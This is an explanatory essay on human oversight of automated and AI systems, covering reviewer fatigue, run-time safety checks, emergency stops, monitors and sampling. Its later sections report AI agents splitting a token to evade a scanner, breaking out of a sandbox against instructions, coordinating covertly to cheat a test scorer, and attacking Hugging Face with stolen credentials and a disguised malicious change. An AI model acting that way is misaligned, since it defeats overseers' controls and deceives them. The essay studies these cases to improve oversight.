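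The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits their claim, but it happened within single sessions. Overseers might recover after a night's sleep, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill. To settle this, researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months and test whether they caught fewer errors.

A critic could object that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This makes overseeing agents harder, but people may still be able to learn to do it, and they have had little time to try.

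### Blame without control

If overseers fail so often, a firm might keep one mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price likewise warn that a human in the loop may be there mainly to bear liability.

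Sterz and colleagues' definition makes this objection more exact. They argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if the first three conditions hold: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who lacks any of these is not responsible for the harm, whatever the job description says. (They warn against reading this as a definition of legal responsibility, which varies from one area of law to another.)

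Suppose a bank requires a clerk to sign 1,600 refusals in an eight-hour day. She has 18 seconds for each file, which takes three minutes to read. If she signs a wrongful refusal, the manager who set the quota is responsible rather than her, on Sterz and colleagues' account. The manager knew how long a file takes to read and could have lowered the quota.

Overseers seem to notice whether they have a meaningful choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are the participants' own perceptions, and an employer or a court may see their role differently.

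Real cases can be harder to judge than the clerk's. In 2018 Elaine Herzberg became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. No group of drivers in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis took less than 0.69 seconds on average to take control, so the alert came too late to help. But the operator had already stopped supervising the car, which had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes. Whether the operator deserves blame depends on whether an ordinary person could have kept watching the road when the car seemed to need no help.

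### What helps

One reply to the objection is that firms should give overseers the power, knowledge and working conditions they lack, so that blaming them would be fair. Some measures help drivers take over faster. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. They were also 1.41 seconds faster with alerts they could hear or feel than with purely visual ones, though that figure comes from five studies or fewer. Neither gain would be enough for a driver overseeing an emergency brake. Cutting a full second from a 2.25-second response would still leave 1.25 seconds, nearly three times the 0.46 seconds available.

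Results for slower decisions are less clear. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later, but they also report Green's finding that the benefits of such measures are inconsistent. Another option is to slow reviewers down deliberately, by making them think about a case for some time before deciding or reach a view before seeing the machine's answer. Forced thinking time partly reduces people's tendency to follow the machine's answer, but it also makes them like the system less. With an instant-credit system, the bank may have time for such delays only on the few files it holds back.

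Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also want firms to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to bar people from reviewing decisions if they would benefit from an approval. These last two measures address intentions, where the Joint Research Centre's participants seem to have fallen short. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals on earlier work in psychology and design, but they give no figures for how much each would improve detection.

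Better interface design can solve some of the problems with oversight work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections mattered. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted their impact. The lecturer fed their corrections into the assistant only once during the study, so the interface had little impact to display. Eight participants are too few to show how common these problems are.

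A firm could measure oversight directly by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Suppose the purchasing company hides 50 false invoices among the payments its accountants check over a month, and they catch 30. Their detection rate is roughly 60%, and the company can repeat the test after changing the length of a shift. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

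They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data against the reviewers. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors and neglect everything else, which would raise the detection rate while real errors got through. The firm would therefore have to make the planted errors resemble real ones, including kinds its reviewers had not seen before. If most of the accountants still missed most of the planted errors after a rest and more training, the firm would have good evidence that the job was beyond them, and little reason to blame the next one who let a false invoice through.

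## Limits set in advance, emergency stops and safe states

People who are too slow to correct a system can decide beforehand what it may do, and a second, simpler machine can enforce those limits at the system's speed. Military aviation already uses this approach. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn while flying an F-16 over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

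*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a safety mechanism sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The mechanism passes on safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones. The controller in the F-16 was a person, but it could also be a neural network. The instructor saw what was wrong within seconds but could do nothing about it. The student survived because engineers had decided before the flight when the computer should pull the aircraft up.

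An emergency brake is also a run-time check on a human driver, and its braking threshold is a decision that people made in advance.

### A run-time check, step by step

A common design for such a check is the Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the simple controller and the decision module beforehand, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains.

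The first step is to define the permitted region, the set of conditions the system must never leave. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A pilot 31 metres from the other aircraft may already be closing too fast to avoid breaking that limit. The check therefore has to use a smaller region, containing only the conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these conditions "recoverable".

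The decision module then tests each action that the complex controller proposes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one such test. The module predicts what would happen if the complex controller stayed in control for one more interval and the simple controller then took over. It allows the action if the system would stay within its limits. In a cruder test, the module shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one interval, and switches to the simple controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

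If an action fails the test, the simple controller takes over. It usually performs less well, but engineers can test it exhaustively, according to *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). Some other designs change the complex controller's command only as much as safety requires instead of handing over control, for example by braking a little harder than the command specified.

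Finally, the module needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this happens once the system is safe and stable. If the module used the same threshold in both directions, a system near that threshold could switch between controllers many times a second. Designers can avoid this by making the return condition stricter or by requiring a person to approve the return.

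This protects the system only if the decision module and the simple controller run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either of them removes the guarantee. Designers therefore have to choose what happens when the check fails. A payment system could block every payment until the check is working again, or it could let every payment through, which keeps the business running but without any limits.

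### Why the check must be faster and simpler than the model

The longer a check takes, the less time is left to react. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so if its check is slow, it has to start braking earlier to be safe.

More precise checks tend to take longer. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes every position the car could reach within a short time, and does so while the car is moving. If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle, or a position another vehicle could reach, a collision-avoiding controller takes over. A formula worked out beforehand needs far less computing, but usually has to leave a wider safety margin because it cannot account for every detail of the situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes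 this trade-off between computing time and safety margin as the central difficulty in designing the switch between controllers.

The check must also be easier to verify than the model, because otherwise it would need a check of its own. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in commercial aviation, manufacturers must show they meet strict safety requirements for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody could establish such a rate for a neural network through test flights alone. A small check may be simple enough for engineers to analyse mathematically, since it only has to recognise danger and respond to it. Verifying the check gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work whenever someone updates that controller.

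Hobbs and colleagues warn that a mathematical guarantee becomes invalid if the real system departs significantly from the equations used to model it. The check also depends on its inputs. The arithmetic of stopping distances is easy to verify, but the measured distance to an obstacle may come from an image-recognition model that fails to detect a pedestrian. The researchers therefore present run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, and still want some confidence in the main controller.

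### One limit for each case

The car in the earlier example travels at 30 metres per second and needs 56.25 metres to stop under full braking. If its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, that adds 6 metres, and if the check runs every 0.05 seconds, that adds up to 1.5 more. The car must then brake for any obstacle within 63.75 metres. If an obstacle appears at 70 metres, the car has about 0.2 seconds before it must brake.

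On a wet road the same car might slow by only 5 metres per second every second, and would then need a threshold of 97.5 metres. If it kept the dry-road threshold, it would hit the obstacle at about 18 metres per second, or 66 km/h. But if engineers always used the wet-road threshold, the car would brake needlessly more often on dry roads, because it would start braking while an attentive driver still had more than a second to respond.

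Suppose the bank's model normally refuses 30% of applicants, and the bank caps refusals at 30.5% over any hour. At 200 applications a second, the bank receives 720,000 an hour. If the applications are independent, random variation typically moves the hourly rate by about 0.05 percentage points, so it would almost never trip the cap, but a real change in who applies might. When the cap trips, the check sends new applications to an older, simpler scoring formula that the bank has already tested.

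A cap of 33% would miss a fault that wrongly refused one applicant in a hundred, because the fault would raise the refusal rate only to 31%. If the model started to refuse more women and fewer men by the same number, the total would not change, so no cap on the total would detect the shift. The bank would need a separate limit for each group.

The purchasing company can put its limit in the software that carries out payments. An agent can request any payment, but the software makes it only if the supplier is on an approved list, the invoice matches an order and the amount is at most €10,000. All other requests wait in a queue for a manager, and this queue serves as the "simple controller".

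If the company instead wrote these rules into the agents' instructions, a persuasive email from a supplier might lead an agent to disregard them. An agent without access to a payment account cannot pay from it, whatever it has read. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats minimising an agent's privileges, through controls outside the generative model, as a specific cybersecurity task for the agent's provider.

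### Bounds that people revise

Manheim compares three ways to set limits in advance. The most secure is a provable envelope, a set of limits that can be proved to keep the system safe. For example, one set of rules for self-driving cars requires each car to stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. Mathematicians can prove that no cars will collide if they all obey the rules. Such a proof requires a full understanding of how the system behaves, which engineers have for braking cars but nobody has for the credit market.

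A fixed rule of thumb is easier to set than a limit derived from a model of the system, but without a model it gives much weaker assurance. Stock exchanges, for example, use "circuit breakers" that limit how far prices can move, and setting these limits doesn't require a model of the market.

Manheim proposes something in between, called a dynamic safety envelope. Software enforces the current bounds at machine speed and watches for signs that conditions have changed, while people revise the bounds at their own pace. His example is a system that automatically bans accounts for spreading propaganda. An attacker could feed it misleading messages so that it learned to ban innocent users. If the system detected a sudden change in the accounts' behaviour, it could stop itself or leave the new data out of its training until someone had reviewed it. Another bound could specify which kinds of account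 the system may suspend without human review.

He adds that a regulator or an industry body could set the bounds instead of the firm that runs the system. That would help where the firm profits from loose limits.

Manheim offered this as a stopgap, and in 2018 he knew of no existing system of the kind. The proposal is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than a trial. The software may misjudge a change in conditions, and if it can loosen its own bounds, a single mistake could remove the protection just when people need it. It would be safer to let the software tighten the bounds by itself but let only people loosen them. An attacker who changed the accounts' behaviour slowly enough might also avoid detection.

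### Five ways to intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions several things that an overseer should be able to do. They are easy to confuse:

- Disregarding an output means not acting on it.
- Overriding an output means putting another decision in its place.
- Reversing an output means undoing it after it has taken effect.
- Stopping a system means preventing it from producing any more outputs.
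- Moving a system to a safe state means bringing it, and whatever it controls, into a condition where it causes no unacceptable harm.

When an agent recommends a supplier, the purchasing manager can disregard the recommendation or override it by ordering from someone else. If the agent has already paid, he can try to reverse the payment by requesting a refund. He can stop all 40 agents by cutting their power. To bring them to a safe state, he might have them complete or cancel their open orders before withdrawing their access to the company's accounts.

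A person can disregard a system's output only if it has no effect until someone uses it. This is true of a recommendation but not of an automatic emergency brake, which acts directly on the wheels.

Stopping the bank's model prevents more wrong refusals but does not reverse the ones already made. If the bank reverses those but keeps the model running, it will soon have more to reverse.

Reversing a decision may also leave its effects in place. In the earlier example, a wrongly refused applicant lost a flat if the money did not arrive within two days. The bank can approve the loan on the third day, but the applicant has already lost the flat. An overseer therefore needs to know how long a decision's effects can still be undone.

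A person's power to override a system can also have limits set in advance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping in cars, lets a driver override the system by braking harder than it does. But the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The designers have decided that the system should sometimes prevail over the driver, which may well be right when the driver has just woken up and grabbed the wheel.

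### How much harm comes before the stop

If harm builds up at a steady rate, the amount done before a stop takes effect is

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect).

Suppose the bank's model starts wrongly refusing one applicant in a hundred, which is two people a second. The hourly refusal rate crosses the 30.5% cap after about 30 minutes. If crossing the cap only alerts an employee, who takes 20 minutes to decide, and the change then takes a minute to reach every server, the bank wrongly refuses 6,120 people over the full 51 minutes.

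An instant stop button would spare 120 of them, halving the time to detection would spare 1,800, and letting the check switch models without waiting for the employee would spare 2,400. A firm that demonstrates a fast stop button may therefore have improved the step that makes the least difference.

The formula assumes a constant rate. If an error spreads from one agent to others, the rate rises during the delay, so the total has to be added up moment by moment.

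### When stopping is dangerous

A program that only recommends suppliers can safely stop at any moment, but a car whose software shuts down at 130 km/h with nobody at the wheel is very dangerous. Regulation 157 therefore specifies in detail how an automated lane-keeping system must stop.

These systems control both steering and speed for long periods. They may operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The current version of the rules is the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), which tracks changes to the rules, lists another supplement to this series for a vote in March 2027.

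When the system can no longer continue, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally at least ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder.

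At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, more than half a kilometre in total. Full braking would halve the braking distance, but it would also surprise the driver behind, who needs about 1.5 seconds to react. Under the regulation, any braking above 5 m/s² is an emergency manoeuvre, which is for imminent collisions.

The system must also choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder. If it cannot reach a better place, it stops in its own lane, which could be dangerous on a busy motorway. This is presumably why manufacturers may offer speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, it may not move off again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before reactivating the system.

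No stopping place is perfectly safe, and the wording of standards and draft rules has become more modest to reflect this. In January 2020, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defined the condition as one that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June the definition referred only to reducing the risk of a crash. A draft amendment to new global rules for self-driving vehicles similarly replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Those rules also exist as a draft UN regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

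### What a half-finished task leaves behind

Stopping a software agent can leave a task half finished, which can cause problems even though nothing physically crashes. Suppose an agent that is changing suppliers has cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one when the manager halts all 40 agents. The company now has no order, and the warehouse may run out of stock. If an agent is halted after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay again when it restarts.

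Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that an agent's memory of a conversation, its record of an unfinished task and its authority to act are separate. Stopping the program may erase the memory but leave the authority intact, so another program with the same login could carry on spending. The company should therefore withdraw the agents' access as part of the stop.

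The company can also design tasks to be easier to interrupt. The agent could place the new order before it cancels the old one, so that an interruption leaves the company with too much stock for a while rather than too little. Each payment could carry a unique number, so that the bank ignores a repeat. Zhu and Cai include checkpoints and recovery procedures in the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and turns its outputs into actions. A checkpoint would let a restarted agent resume from a known position, but someone would first have to compare the agent's record of what it had finished with the supplier's, because the agent's could be wrong.

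Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. A manager who can halt the agents in a second may hesitate if his staff would then need two days to sort out the open orders.

### Harms that no limit anticipates

People can only set limits on harms they have thought of. A bank might not think to cap refusals of people who have recently moved house, so its model could refuse thousands of them without breaking a rule.

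One reply is to list what a system may do and hold everything else. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a later version of the experiment with the AI-run vending machine, in which Anthropic used improved models and gave the agent an AI "CEO". The agent did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A list of permitted products would have held the fish order even if nobody had foreseen it, along with orders for anything else not on the list.

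Another approach is to limit a consequence whatever its cause. A cap on daily losses works equally well against a misread price, a fraudulent supplier and a fault nobody has imagined. The objection still holds for unmeasured harms from permitted actions, as with the applicants who had moved house. Such limits make it more important to review past decisions, which is how the bank would find out which limit it lacked.

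### Small actions that add up

Actions that pass every test individually can still add up to serious harm. In the original vending-machine experiment, no single discount mattered much, but over a month the business lost money. A purchasing agent with a limit of €10,000 per payment could send a fraudulent supplier €9,900 ten times in an hour.

A cumulative budget addresses this by counting actions together. Suppose the company allows its agents to spend €60,000 a day in total, and they have spent €58,000 when one requests another €4,000. The payment is well below the individual limit, but it would bring the total to €62,000, so the check holds it. The budget has to cover all the agents, because 40 agents with separate allowances of €60,000 could spend €2.4 million. The check must also process requests one at a time, because two agents that asked at the same moment could otherwise both spend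 the last €2,000.

The budget limits losses even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. The agents can lose at most €60,000 before a person looks if someone reviews the accounts daily, or €420,000 if the review is weekly. A budget works best when software can count the harm. The research leader's agent in the earlier example turned away too many students, and a budget would have helped only if she had thought to count students separately.

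### Stops that nobody triggers

Someone also has to specify what triggers an automatic stop. The misread price looked like any other price, so no alarm went off.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by requiring regular evidence that all is well. Under Regulation 157, the system treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It therefore doesn't have to recognise every reason why a driver might be unable to take over, such as falling asleep or fainting. When the driver seems unavailable, the system gives a warning and, if nothing changes within 15 seconds, asks the driver to take over. It waits another ten seconds before it begins to stop. The whole process can take nearly a minute, but the car is still driving normally, so the rate of harm is low. The purchasing company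 could copy the idea by letting its agents' spending authority expire each evening unless a manager renews it, though the manager might start renewing it without checking.

A delay before irreversible actions gives people time to notice errors that no trigger caught. If payments to new suppliers wait for 24 hours, an accountant may spot the wrong price in the daily accounts, or the supplier may call to query it. The delay has to be longer than people need to find the error and cancel the payment. It can be limited to actions that are hard to undo, so the agents can keep comparing prices and drafting orders at full speed.

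Finally, the company can hold a suspicious payment and let unrelated ones continue. A false alarm then disrupts so little that a manager will be willing to act on a suspicion. The difficulty is knowing which actions are unrelated. If an agent misread the price of steel, the company should hold the steel payment and every order based on that price, but not an order for office chairs. Software can separate them only if the information behind each order is stored with it. Without that record, the company has to guess or halt all 40 agents.

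## Automated monitors, alerts to people and review by sampling

A run-time check enforces only the limits that people thought to set. To find other harms, a firm can use software called a monitor to screen every decision and send suspicious ones to people, who also review a random sample of the rest. If the monitor only raises alerts, whether it prevents harm depends on how many alerts people get and how they respond.

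### What each kind of monitor can detect

A drift monitor compares a system's recent inputs or outputs with those of a reference period. The bank's hourly cap on refusals is a simple example. Drift monitors work well for faults that affect many people but often miss rare ones. If a fault made the system wrongly refuse one applicant in 10,000, the daily refusal rate would rise from 30% to 30.01%, which is less than its normal random variation. A drift monitor would also miss a fault that was already there in the reference period, and it might raise an alert just because a recession had changed who applied for loans. Agents can drift even if nobody updates them because they accumulate memory and adjust to feedback while in use, as Nannini and colleagues explain.

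To find out whether its decisions have got worse, the bank needs "ground truth", meaning reliable information about what the right decisions were. It may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The US standards agency NIST (2026) used three workshops and a literature review to identify the challenges of monitoring AI systems after release. The consultancy iason, in its summary of the report, lists drift detection and ground truth among them.

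A rule monitor compares each action with a written rule, such as a ban on payments above €10,000. Its alerts are easy to understand because people wrote the rule and can look up its purpose. But it detects only what the rule describes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after a scanner stopped one of the company's models from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces so that the scanner would not detect it.

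An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever differs from it, as the neural networks in the CMS trigger do with collisions, so it can catch problems that nobody has thought of. But unusual activity is often harmless, such as a large order before a holiday, and harmful activity can look normal, as the misread price did.

A second AI model can review an agent's actions and, in some systems, its written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. Such a monitor could compare an order with the supplier's original message and detect that the prices differ. It can also assess whether a series of harmless-looking steps would together cause harm. However, engineers can't verify it as they can a simple check, and that is the main advantage of simple checks.

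### How many people the alerts need

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the bank's decisions is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of the harmful decisions and 1% of the others. (These rates are invented, but they would be reasonably good for a real monitor.) Then 1,728 of the day's 17.28 million decisions are harmful, and the monitor flags about 1,555 of them, along with about 172,800 harmless ones. The bank's staff get roughly 174,000 alerts a day, and less than 1% of them are for harmful decisions.

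Nearly all the monitor's alerts are false, even though it is right far more often than it is wrong. Harmless decisions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

If each alert takes three minutes and a reviewer reads for six hours a day, one person can handle 120 alerts a day. The bank would need about 1,450 reviewers, compared with 108,000 to read everything. But each reviewer would see about one real case a day among 119 false alarms, which encourages approval fatigue.

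Fifty reviewers can handle 6,000 alerts a day. If the monitor still caught 90% of the harmful decisions, it could raise only about 4,450 false alarms a day, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall nearly fortyfold, from 1% to about 0.026%. Even then, only about a quarter of the alerts would be for harmful decisions.

The bank could raise the score that triggers an alert, but the monitor would then miss more harmful decisions. The bank could instead combine two monitors. The table shows the results if each has the same error rates as before and, except in the last row, the two make their mistakes independently.

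| Arrangement | Harmful decisions caught per day | Alerts per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,555 | 174,000 | 1,450 |
| Alert if either monitor flags a decision | 1,711 | 346,000 | 2,880 |
| Alert only if both flag it | 1,400 | 3,100 | 26 |
| Alert only if both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1,400 | 88,000 | 730 |

If the two monitors make mistakes independently, requiring both to agree looks like an excellent tradeoff, since the bank misses 155 real cases a day and needs only 26 reviewers. But an unusual but honest application that confuses one monitor may well confuse the other, and the bank's results would then be closer to those in the last row.

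### What a random sample can show

Alerts cover only the decisions that the bank's monitor flags. To learn about the others, the bank can have people review decisions chosen at random.

If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives, when *n* is large, a simple rule:

after *n* random reviews without an error, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

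To show that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the bank therefore needs to review about 30,000 decisions without finding an error, which would take fifty reviewers five days. It would need about the same number of reviews if it made a hundred times as many decisions. Sampling is the only form of human review that takes hardly any more work as the system gets faster.

The 3/*n* bound applies only if reviewers find no errors, and a single error raises it to about 4.7/*n*. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 will contain three errors on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, as the accountants in the earlier example did with false invoices, the bound becomes 5/*n* and the bank needs 50,000 reviews that find no errors.

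Even after a good result, there could still be about 1,700 harmful decisions a day if the error rate were just under one in 10,000.

Sampling is also poor at finding errors concentrated in one place or a short period. Suppose the model wrongly refuses all 500 applicants from one small town on one day. Fifty reviewers see one file in 2,880, so there is an 84% chance that their sample includes none of those 500 files. The bank's overall error rate could be very low even though nobody in the town could get a loan that day. The reviewers' result also does not apply to faults that begin after they finish.

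Finally, the rule treats a wrongly refused €200 loan and a fraudulent €2 million one as equal errors, and the second kind may be too rare to appear in any sample small enough for the bank to review. The bank can partly solve this by sampling some groups more heavily, for example by reviewing every loan above €1 million and drawing a separate sample for each region. But the 3/*n* limit applies to each sample separately, so 3,000 clean reviews for each of twenty regions would take 60,000 reviews and only show that each region's error rate was below one in 1,000.

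The entries in the purchasing agents' log depend on one another, so the company's reviewers should sample whole purchases, each with the supplier's message, the order and the payment, instead of single entries.

Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance software company Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that no serious technology leader regards a sampled audit as real oversight of systems that change thousands of times a second. He is right that a sample will rarely catch a fault in time to stop it. But without samples, the bank would have little idea what kinds of error its monitor was missing.

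### Watching long-running agents

OpenAI found in 2026 that checking single actions was not enough for one of its own models, which it had built to work on hard problems for very long periods and had released to some of its staff. In one test, they told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

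After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect what happened and resume the work if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI re-created a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low-severity.

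This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the staffing calculation for it. The company also tested the safeguards on the failures that had prompted it to build them, which gives little evidence of how they would handle new ones. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it did no damage because it timed out.

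The first version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less often, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. That is possible if the monitor itself improved, but raising the alert threshold alone would have made it miss more problems.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a message board they improvised in a shared store of software packages. In about five days they exchanged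 over 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of the company's security tools flagged suspicious scanning of the network on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They took it offline, closed the routes the agents had used, and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

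The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, when Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company detected the problem early and had ample time to react, but did not understand what it had found. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because the July agents used a different weakness and a new board. But if someone had asked why isolated agents were talking to one another, they might have been slower to let the tests resume.

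People probably could not have read everything during the three-day attack. At 30 seconds a message, twenty people could roughly have kept up with the message board, if they could have understood it. But METR found that the messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, which was in the records of each agent's actions and reasoning. METR examined about 1,300 of these records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged two million tokens, they would contain about two billion words. All 1,450 of the bank's reviewers, reading 250 words a minute for six hours a day, would need about 15 days to read them once.

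METR sent two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. These AI analysts produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expects that other errors remain, but says an investigation like this would have been impossible in that time without AI help.

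To check how complete their records were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can support a claim like that. If they had traced all 100 messages, the 3/*n* rule would put the missing share below 3%.

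OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. It is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research tests, after earlier concentrating on its staff's use of coding agents.

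An hour would have been quick enough for an attack that built up over days. It would be too slow for the purchasing company, whose agents paid the wrong price after twenty minutes. At the bank, a fault that wrongly refused two people a second would affect 7,200 people in an hour.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and the June alert had reached people too.

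### Whether this is still human oversight

Kazim wants AI to monitor AI while people define the rules and thresholds, design the system and answer for its failures. The definition of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* allows much of this. People can use technology for support and monitor aggregated behaviour instead of single outputs, and the paper gives the example of an automatic warning when an important measure goes out of bounds. But people must still do some of the monitoring themselves, so a bank where nobody looked at the alerts would not meet the definition.

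A monitor may share the blind spots of the system it watches. If the bank trained both on its past decisions, and its loan officers used to refuse people from one district unfairly, both models would treat those refusals as normal. METR saw a similar problem with its AI analysts, which often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no evidence that either analyst was lying, but could not rule it out. This does not prove that using the same model caused the error, since a different model might have read the record just as charitably.

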